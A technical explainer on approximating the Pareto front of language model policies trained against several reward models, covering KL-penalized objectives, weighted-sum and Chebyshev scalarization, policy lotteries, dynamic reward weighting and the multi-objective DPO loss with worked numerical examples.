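# Approximating the Pareto front of language model policies across multiple reward models

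## Several reward models and no agreed weighting

Multi-objective alignment trains language models against several measures of a good answer at once. The measures usually come from reward models, separate models that each take a prompt and a response and return a score. The scores often conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a question about medication may score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. To train one language model on both scores, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. When nobody has agreed on the weights, developers can train for a range of balances and choose among the results afterwards. The Pareto front consists of the best achievable balances, those where no score can be raised without lowering another. There are endlessly many possible balances, so in practice every method only approximates the front.

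### Policies, reward models and adapters

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the language-model case is much simpler than the classic one of an agent moving through an environment, because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, and the model receives one reward at the end.

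A reward model supplies that reward. Developers typically train it on comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred response higher. Then, during fine-tuning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kind of response that scored well.

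A reward model only approximates human judgement, though, and a policy under enough optimization pressure will drift towards responses that score well and read badly. Trainers therefore subtract a charge for drifting, the KL penalty, and maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model, the saved copy from which fine-tuning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy itself produces. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely have given. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point; a small β leaves it more room to chase reward.

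With N reward models, a policy has a list of expected rewards, R₁(π) to R_N(π), each an average score over prompts and responses. The common way to train on such a list is scalarization, which means turning it into one number. Let w₁ to w_N be reward weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use an objective that comes to

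w₁R₁(π) + … + w_N R_N(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

when the charge for drifting is a KL penalty. Each choice of w poses its own optimization problem, and the solutions can differ a great deal.

Adapters greatly reduce the disk space needed to store many solutions, which would be impractical to keep as full copies of a large model. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained only a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has low rank. At GPT-3's width, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 addition holds about 98,000. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes with adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

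*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, the lowest possible. It attributes this to how little information a reward carries, perhaps one bit per response. One of its training runs provided 320,000 bits in total, while the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. The rewards in these experiments checked whether mathematical answers were correct, so for reward models of helpfulness or humour, support for the conclusion comes more from this argument than from experiments.

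### Criteria or people

Reward models can represent different criteria or different people. Most experiments use criteria. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) names helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as values that trade off against one another. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained news summarizers with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. A reward model can also represent a person or a group. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a system by Bakker and colleagues that drafts consensus statements on moral and political issues. Its developers first trained reward models to predict what individual people would prefer, then combined the predictions using a social welfare function, a formula that reduces many people's satisfaction to one value.

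The algebra is the same whether the rewards represent criteria or people, but the meaning of w changes. When they represent criteria, w describes what one user or application needs, and a user can choose it by taste. When they represent people, w sets how much each person counts, which nobody can settle by taste. Choosing w is also harder in this case because a score of 0.6 from one person's reward model need not mean the same satisfaction as 0.6 from another's.

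Some experiments fit neither description well. For a conversational assistant, Rame and colleagues used reward models that all score an answer's adequacy but differ in architecture and training. A conflict between two such models may reflect errors in one of them rather than a disagreement about values.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a developer has four policies and has measured the expected rewards of each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

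| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the standard definition. Here B dominates D, with 0.65 against 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.48 against 0.30 on harmlessness. This is the only pair in which one policy dominates the other. Going from A to B lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness, and so does going from B to C.

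A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of expected rewards of these policies. In the example, the front consists of (0.90, 0.25), (0.65, 0.48) and (0.55, 0.52). A person loses nothing by ignoring D as long as B is available, whatever balance of the two rewards they want.

Pareto-optimality is a weak standard. B dominates D, but none of A, B and C dominates another, so choosing among those three requires further information, such as weights. Pareto-optimality also does not guarantee balance, since A is Pareto-optimal but has the lowest harmlessness of the four. Someone who had to choose between A and D might reasonably choose D.

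### Choosing weights before or after training

In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually picks the weights first, trains a policy, looks at its behaviour, then adjusts the weights and repeats until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "semi-blind" because the engineer sees only a few of the possible combinations and may stop at an acceptable policy that is far from the best one. Their example is controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both fast and smoothly. An initial study combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining them and found better policies.

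Weights are hard to choose partly because they are a poor guide to outcomes. Among the four policies above, ignoring the KL penalty, equal weights select A, the most lopsided, with a weighted sum of 0.575 against 0.565 for B. Lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.47 changes the choice to B, which scores 0.25 lower on helpfulness and 0.23 higher on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues similarly note that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that the policy trained with weights (0.75, 0.25) does not behave as they intended. It is much easier to choose between policies when their results can be compared directly.

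An engineer who sets the weights for a water reservoir is guessing what the government and the residents prefer, and Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not set the weights in important decisions. Rame and colleagues apply this argument to language models, where a single policy fixes the trade-off for every user. Kirk and colleagues add that few people supply the training comparisons, typically under 100 crowdworkers, and that in one project five contractors produced half the data. They call the result a "tyranny of the crowdworker". On this view, a single policy is already personalized, but to the crowdworkers rather than its users. Postponing the choice of w solves only part of this problem, since the same few crowdworkers may have labelled the data behind every reward model in the set.

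Keeping the rewards separate also has smaller advantages. When preferences change, a developer with a range of policies can switch to another without retraining. Separate scores also make a decision easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single reward, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. If the rewards are separate, the owner learns that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and can then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

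None of this applies where the weights are known and unlikely to change. Hayes and colleagues recommend a single policy in that case, which also takes less compute.

A more serious objection is that giving people the policy they want may harm them or others. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalized models could reinforce users' biases and narrow the range of information they see, and that together these effects could polarize a society. They propose "personalisation within bounds", with three tiers of control. Governments or international bodies set restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company that provides the model adds its own, and users adjust the model within those limits. Rame and colleagues endorse the idea and suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could mark the boundaries. In the running example, a provider might refuse to offer any policy with harmlessness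 below 0.40, which would rule out A and leave users to choose between B and C.

It is hard to say from this evidence how much weight the objection deserves. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023, before companies had rolled out personalized language models at scale, and they inferred many of the risks by analogy with social media and recommender systems. The closest they come to direct evidence is a finding by Perez and colleagues that models with more training on human feedback tend to repeat a user's opinions back, but that finding concerns ordinary single-policy models. The danger probably depends on what the reward models measure. A user who puts all the weight on a reward model of their own political group might end up in an echo chamber, which is unlikely to happen to someone who only turns up humour.

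### Fronts depend on how people train

A reader can find the front in a table of four policies, but nobody can find it this way for a real language model, because training could produce far too many policies to search. A better starting model, more data or a different learning algorithm might produce a new policy. If the developer in the example changed the training recipe and obtained a policy at (0.70, 0.50), that policy would dominate B, and B would no longer be on the front.

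Rame and colleagues therefore define Pareto-optimality relative to the models that a shared training procedure can reach. As a reference, they use policies trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards, with everything else held constant. This reference is not the true front, because mixtures of separately trained models scored above it in one of their image-generation experiments. Kim and colleagues similarly measure optimality by what the available fine-tuning procedure achieves.

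*MATO* (2026) compares methods as the weight on helpfulness falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and the weight on humour rises. Several methods that involve training gave smooth, evenly spread fronts but generally lower scores. Two methods that skip training and put both preferences into one prompt scored higher, but their points were so badly spread that changing the weights gave little control over the balance between the two.

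The front also depends on which reward models are used. If a third reward model is added for humour, and D scores highest on it of the four policies, then B no longer dominates D, and D joins the front. Any number that summarizes a front, such as hypervolume (the area or volume of reward combinations that the front's policies dominate), also depends on the choice of reward models.

Methods for producing a front differ mainly in what they have to train, and Lee and colleagues sort them this way. The most direct method trains a separate policy for every weighting, so eleven weightings require eleven training runs. A second approach needs fewer runs because it trains one expert per reward and then mixes the experts, either by averaging their parameters, as in the rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues, or by combining their predictions. The mixing coefficients λ, which set how much of each expert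 goes into the mixture, are easy to confuse with the reward weights w, but setting λ equal to w need not give the best policy for w. The third option is to train one conditioned policy that takes w as an input, either as text in the prompt or through its adapters, and changes its behaviour to match.

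## Which trade-offs a weighted sum of rewards can reach

Training one policy per weighting relies on a weighted sum of the rewards, as do most of the methods that need less compute. If a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes no weighted sum, a developer will never find it by changing w. Whether such policies exist depends mainly on whether a policy may pick its response at random, although papers on language models often state that they do exist.

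Suppose a prompt about medication has three possible responses. A full answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and a partial answer scores 0.4 on both. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt, so there are three deterministic policies. None dominates another, so the partial answer is Pareto-optimal among them, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the weighted sum is w for the full answer, 1 − w for the refusal and 0.4 for the partial answer, and the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

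A Pareto-optimal point is called supported if it maximizes some weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. The partial answer is unsupported. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would be supported, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that training eventually covers every supported point if it varies w densely and nearly solves the problem for each w. The guarantee does not include unsupported points.

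Language models can randomize, though. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the partial answer. The partial answer is therefore not Pareto-optimal once randomized policies are allowed, so maximizing a weighted sum should not select it.

### Why lotteries close the gaps

The same thing happens in general. Take any two policies π_A and π_B, and toss a biased coin before each response, using π_A with probability t and π_B otherwise. The result is itself a policy, which gives response y the probability tπ_A(y|x) + (1 − t)π_B(y|x). An expected reward is an average of scores weighted by these probabilities, so on every reward the new policy gets

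R_i = t·R_i(π_A) + (1 − t)·R_i(π_B)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the expected rewards move along the straight line from one policy's expected rewards to the other's. The set of attainable expected rewards therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

If v is a Pareto-optimal point, the region of points that would beat v on all rewards is also convex and contains no attainable point. With two rewards, this region is the quadrant above and to the right of v. A straight line (a plane or its equivalent if there are more rewards) can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and here it must pass through v. For some weights w, all points on that line have the same weighted sum as v, and no attainable point has a higher one. None of the weights can be negative, because the region extends without limit in every reward's direction and a negative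 weight would put part of it on the wrong side of the line. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one. Every Pareto-optimal point therefore maximizes some weighted sum, so it is supported.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proved that the attainable set is convex even when an agent passes through many states and makes a new random choice in each. Researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front. The language-model case is simpler because the whole response counts as one action. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that with finitely many states and actions the set is a convex polytope, a shape with corners and flat faces.

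Lotteries also let a few trained policies replace many. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes building the rest of the front by mixing policies that are optimal for some weighted sum, but warns that only neighbours on the front should be mixed. Among the four policies of the previous section, an even lottery between A and C gives a helpfulness of 0.725 and a harmlessness of 0.385. A lottery that uses A 30% of the time and B 70% gives the same helpfulness and a higher harmlessness of 0.411.

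### Zero weights and flat stretches

Conversely, if every weight is positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy would have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction.

A weighted sum with a zero weight may not yield a Pareto-optimal policy. Qiu and colleagues give an example with one option at (0.8, 0.2) and another at (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first reward, the two tie, and training may return either. The second option dominates the first, which is still weakly Pareto-optimal because nothing beats it on every reward at once. Lee and colleagues point out that this can happen wherever a weight is zero, including when developers train an expert for a single reward. A small positive weight on the other reward breaks the tie. On a polytope, using only positive weights excludes no Pareto-optimal policy in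 principle, since Qiu and colleagues prove that such weights reach all of them.

Flat stretches of the front cause more trouble. In the medication example, the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, every lottery on the line gets the same score, and with any other weights, one of the two ends scores highest. A developer who wants (0.5, 0.5) therefore has to use equal weights, and training may still stop anywhere along the line. Lu, Herman and Yu observe that almost all weights lead to a corner, which is also why a small change in the weights switched the choice from A to B in the four-policy example. They think weighted sums perform badly in practice because of this instability and because most algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies.

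To fix this, they added a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. The bonus bends the flat faces outwards, so each weighting has exactly one optimum, which moves smoothly as w changes. On four simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, the resulting algorithm learned faster and scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods. On one of the tasks, however, the largest bonus they tried lowered the final score.

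### A lottery or a compromise

The person asking about medication might well prefer the partial answer to a coin toss between full instructions and a refusal. The coin toss's expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5) don't reflect this preference, because neither of its possible responses scores 0.5 on both rewards.

The disagreement is about whether to average the scores before or after judging them. Suppose a response is only as good as its lower score. Averaging before judging makes the lottery worth 0.5 and the partial answer 0.4. Judging each response before averaging makes the lottery worth 0, since both of its responses have a zero, and leaves the partial answer at 0.4. Reinforcement learning researchers call the first quantity the scalarized expected return and the second the expected scalarized return. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, so the order matters only when people judge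 in some other way.

Averaging over responses first seems reasonable when the total matters, such as the number of harmful answers a company gives in a year. A user who asks once and acts on the reply has more reason to judge each response individually. When the rewards represent two people, the lottery at least gives each an even chance of their favourite answer. Whether that is fairer than a compromise is a question about group welfare.

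A developer who wants the compromise can train on a single reward, the lower of each response's two rewards. The partial answer scores highest on that measure. It is not on the Pareto front of expected rewards, because it is dominated there.

Given a thousand prompts like this one, a deterministic policy could also get expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5) by answering 500 in full and refusing the other 500. This weakens the objection that deterministic policies leave gaps in the front, because the gaps become small when there are many varied prompts. A plotted front therefore does not show whether a model balances two aims in every answer or alternates between them.

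### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the best policy for each w has an exact formula. For a prompt x, let w·r(x,y) be the weighted sum of the scores of response y, and define

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

w·r(x,y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

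Substituting this into the training objective, for any policy π and a fixed prompt, leaves

expected w·r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The term with Z does not depend on π. The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w is the unique optimum. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a more general version that covers other penalties. They also note that computing the normalizing factor is nearly impossible because it requires summing over every possible response. Developers therefore train towards π_w instead of calculating it.

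In the medication example, suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, β is 0.2 and the weights are equal. The weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing them by β and exponentiating gives about 12.18, 12.18 and 7.39. Dividing these by their total gives probabilities of about 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233, so both expected rewards are about 0.477.

| Policy | Expected rewards | KL from reference | Objective at β = 0.2 |
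|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (0.467, 0.467) | 0 | 0.467 |
| π_w | (0.477, 0.477) | 0.024 | 0.472 |
| 50/50 lottery | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.405 | 0.419 |

On rewards alone, the lottery dominates π_w. But the lottery never gives the partial answer, which the reference model gives a third of the time, so it incurs a large penalty for diverging from the reference. If closeness to the reference counts as a third objective, π_w is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was at least as good on all three and better on one would have a higher value of the objective that π_w maximizes.

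So the trade-off depends on β as well as w. Lowering β to 0.05 moves the optimum to (0.494, 0.494), closer to the lottery. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty also keeps the policy from jumping across flat stretches of the front when the weights change slightly (with a uniform reference model, the two differ only by a constant). Without a penalty, changing the weights from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49) moves the policy to the full answer at (1, 0). With β = 0.2, the same change moves it to about (0.496, 0.458).

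### Limited networks and real training runs

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless object in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed linear weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They argue that this is especially serious for language models, where the mapping from parameters to rewards is highly non-linear. They cite the survey discussed above and the guide by Hayes and colleagues for the theoretical claim, but both works also say that policies found with weighted sums are enough when policies may randomize.

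Whether weighted sums miss parts of the front depends on which expected rewards the network can reach, so a complicated mapping from parameters to rewards does not create gaps by itself. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma et al., 2024) proves that weighted sums recover the whole front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training finds the maximum for every w. The paper calls these assumptions "easy to satisfy", which seems optimistic for a small adapter trained for a few hundred steps.

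A toy model shows what can go wrong when the first assumption fails. Suppose a network has one adjustable number θ, and chooses the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and e², respectively. At θ = 0 it mostly gives the partial answer, and its expected rewards are about (0.42, 0.42). Raising θ moves the rewards towards (1, 0), and lowering θ moves them towards (0, 1). No setting of θ dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal for this network. But the front lies below the straight line between its ends, and training on any weighted sum pushes θ towards one end or the other. The network also cannot represent the 50/50 lottery, which would be better than θ = 0 on both rewards.

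Real networks have millions of parameters and so far more capacity than this, and nobody seems to have measured how far a language model's front dips inward for lack of capacity. Failures of the second assumption are probably more common. Training stops early, settles on one style of response, or learns one reward faster than another. The resulting policies are a finite set of points, and the front they form can easily dip inward between them.

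A developer who cares only about average rewards can fill such a dent in the Pareto front without more training, by sending each request at random to one of the two policies on either side of it. The objection of Lu, Wang and colleagues therefore matters most to people who want a compromise in each response, or who cannot run two policies.

### Chebyshev scalarization

The best-known alternative to the weighted sum looks at shortfalls. For each reward, let z_i be a target slightly above the best score that any policy can reach on it. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) chooses the policy that minimizes

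max over i of w_i · (z_i − R_i(π))

Chebyshev scalarization minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the targets. In the medication question, with equal weights and targets of about 1, this shortfall is 0.5 for the full answer, 0.5 for the refusal and 0.3 for the partial answer. Among these three deterministic policies, Chebyshev scalarization therefore selects the partial answer, the unsupported point that no weighted sum can select. If lotteries are allowed, it selects the 50/50 lottery instead, which has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25.

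For policies that may randomize, the Chebyshev formula adds no new Pareto-optimal points, but it gives better control over flat stretches of the front. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two options at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). A weighted sum with weights (2/3, 1/3) selects the corner at (0.8, 0.2). The Chebyshev formula with the same weights and targets of about 0.8 selects (0.6, 0.4), where the first reward falls short by 0.2 and the second by 0.4. Under this formula, each point on the line between the two options has its own weights. When several policies tie, some may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

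The formula is harder to train on than a weighted sum because only the reward with the largest weighted shortfall counts at any moment, and which reward that is can switch abruptly. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu) reports that the formula often makes training unstable in robotics. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, so that every reward contributes to each update.

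The evidence on language models is mixed. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness and harmlessness with both weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarization, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Weighted sums gave a slightly larger hypervolume for both starting models (0.322 against 0.317 and 0.337 against 0.334). They also spread the points more evenly, which is where Chebyshev should have had the advantage. The gaps in hypervolume are small enough to be noise, but they fit the convexity result, which implies that weighted sums should not miss much. By contrast, Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, trained protein language models with smooth Chebyshev scalarization and got the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings. Their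 labelled datasets were small, which makes training less likely to find the true optimum for each w.

### Changing the weights during training

Chebyshev scalarization can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights change during training. The largest number in a list equals the largest weighted average of the list, so Qiu and colleagues rewrite the formula with a second set of weights, u, chosen to make the total shortfall as large as possible. Their algorithm alternates between shifting u towards the rewards with the largest weighted shortfalls and improving the policy for the current weights.

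Lu, Wang and colleagues also adjust the reward during training, in two ways. Their hypervolume-guided method starts from weights that a person has chosen. After each training step it measures the new checkpoint on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume the checkpoint adds to the best ones so far. It then multiplies the reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume)

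The factor is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The factor multiplies the whole weighted sum, so the ratios between the weights stay the same. The method strengthens the training signal after progress but does not change the trade-off being optimized, so it is not obvious how it would reach a point that fixed weights cannot.

They tested it by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Simple rules gave each response three separate rewards of 0 or 1, for a correct answer, for being shorter than the recent average, and for clarity, meaning it used explicit step words such as "first" and "second". They compared three weightings under several reinforcement learning algorithms. For two of the algorithms, the table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over each front.

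| Algorithm and weighting | Fixed weights | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
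| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

The method improved on all three measures in two of the six comparisons and had mixed results in the other four. With a third algorithm, REINFORCE, it did better on all three measures under two of the weightings. The GRPO results are hard to interpret because GRPO, in its standard form, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. A factor that multiplies all the rewards should therefore largely cancel out, and some of the GRPO differences may be variation between runs.

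The other method does change the ratios, and it needs no weights from a person. At each step, it raises the weight of a reward if training on that reward also helps the others or if the model still has a lot to learn from it. Under GRPO, it reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. The most accurate fixed weighting matched that accuracy but used 831 tokens and had a clarity of 0.948. Under REINFORCE, the method beat all three fixed weightings on every measure. Under RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer responses but was less accurate than the efficiency-focused weighting (0.820 against 0.830). It also reached its fronts about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

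These improvements seem to come from faster learning more than from reaching a part of the front that fixed weights cannot. The model learned to be concise early, and the method cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the freed weight to accuracy, which was still improving. The fixed-weight baseline is also sensitive to training settings. With the same accuracy-focused weights under GRPO, its responses averaged 701 tokens in the first experiment and 831 in the second, which used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively turned off a limit on the size of updates.

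Lu, Wang and colleagues report that their methods worked less well on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy kept falling as their responses got shorter. Qwen3-8B could improve on all three rewards at once, so it started well inside its Pareto front. Ministral and Llama, where the rewards conflicted, would have been the better test of whether changing the reward weights can reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss.

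## Training one policy for each weighting

The oldest way to train a separate policy for each w is reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. Newer methods learn from recorded comparisons or from a filtered set of responses, so each run takes less compute, but the number of runs stays the same.

### Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum

Multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) needs one reward model per objective, which developers train once and reuse. They then fix the weights w and train a copy of the reference model with ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the score for each response is a weighted sum of all the reward models' scores. The training program subtracts the KL penalty from this sum. When the total stops improving, the developers save the policy and start again from the reference model with the next w.

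The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 runs, three need 66 and four need 286. Multi-objective RLHF is still the usual baseline for methods that use less compute, because it directly optimizes the quantity they try to approximate. But a badly tuned run is a poor baseline, and adding up rewards can cause problems of its own.

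Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found one such problem in GRPO, which divides the summed rewards by their spread. Suppose two responses to the same prompt are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first response earns a total of 0 and the second earns 1, GRPO gives them training signals of −0.71 and +0.71. The signals are the same if the second response meets both criteria and earns 2. Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the signals in the second case. On competition mathematics problems with a limit on response length, this raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for a small DeepSeek model and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. However, dividing each reward by its own spread changes the rewards' relative weights from one prompt to the next, so the training objective is no longer exactly the weighted sum.

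Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximizes the easy one whatever its weight. They got better results by counting the easy reward only when a response reached a threshold on the hard one. For example, a developer could reward brevity only in correct answers. But this changes one of the rewards, so the resulting policies approximate a different front.

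### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because the policy has to keep generating new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on recorded comparisons instead. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which for a single reward r rearranges to

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

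Any policy can therefore also serve as a reward model. The higher a response's probability under the policy relative to the reference model, the higher its implied reward.

To connect rewards to comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Z(x) is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels, and nobody has to calculate it. Let Δ be the difference between the two log-ratios:

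Δ = log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))

The policy then implies that people prefer y₁ with probability σ(βΔ). Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(βΔ), where y₁ is the preferred response. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

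### Deriving the multi-objective version

The simplest way to extend DPO to two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, is to compute the DPO loss on a separate set of comparisons for each objective and minimize the weighted sum of the two losses. Researchers call this DPO loss weighting. It is easy to implement, but the combined loss is not the DPO loss for a weighted sum of the rewards.

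Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived a loss that does aim at the weighted sum of rewards, and called the method multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). They began by putting w·r in place of r in the equation that links reward and policy. Let g_i be the gap between the two responses on reward i, r_i(x,y₁) − r_i(x,y₂). Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ cancels Z(x) again and leaves

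w₁g₁ + … + w_N g_N = βΔ

No dataset records which response people prefer on the weighted sum, however. Each one records choices on a single criterion. So Zhou and colleagues picked one comparison dataset, for reward k, and solved for the gap on that reward:

g_k = (β/w_k)Δ − (1/w_k) · Σ w_i g_i, summing over every i except k

According to the Bradley–Terry model, people choose y₁ on criterion k with probability σ(g_k). Substituting the right-hand side for g_k gives the MODPO loss for a pair in which they chose y₁:

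−log σ( (β/w_k)Δ − (1/w_k) · Σ w_i g_i )

The training program averages this over dataset k. The second term is called the margin, and reward models for the other criteria supply the gaps in it. If w_k is 1, all the other weights are zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The change adds two lines of code to a DPO program.

Developers first train or download the margin reward models, which they reuse for every w, and then run the modified DPO once for each w. A margin reward model can itself be a policy trained with DPO, since every policy implies a reward. With two rewards, that policy is also one end of the front, where all the weight is on the criterion it was trained on.

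The method works even if none of the rewards comes from comparisons. Developers can label pairs at random, which amounts to a reward that is equal for both responses, and put all the real rewards into the margin.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.1. Response y₁ is ahead by 1 on helpfulness and behind by 2 on harmlessness. The expression inside σ is then

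(0.1/0.5)Δ − (1/0.5)(0.5 × −2) = 0.2Δ + 2

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ is 0 and the formula predicts that 88% of people will find y₁ more helpful. The actual share is 73%, because the helpfulness gap is only 1. Averaged over many people's choices, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual share, which requires 0.2Δ + 2 = 1, so Δ = −5. Dividing the weighted gap by β gives the same answer, (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −2)/0.1 = −5.

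If the reference model gave the two responses equal probabilities, the trained policy would favour y₂ by about 148 to 1. The policy trains on helpfulness comparisons, but it moves towards the response that most people judged less helpful, because that response's lead on harmlessness outweighs its deficit on helpfulness.

The loss has this minimum only because people disagree. When y₁ wins a comparison, the loss on that comparison keeps falling as Δ rises, so training on it pushes the policy towards y₁. But the push is weak, since the formula already gives y₁ an 88% chance of winning. A comparison that y₂ wins pushes the other way about seven times as hard. With 73% of choices for y₁ and 27% for y₂, the overall effect is to lower Δ. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the model has to learn this balance from similar pairs.

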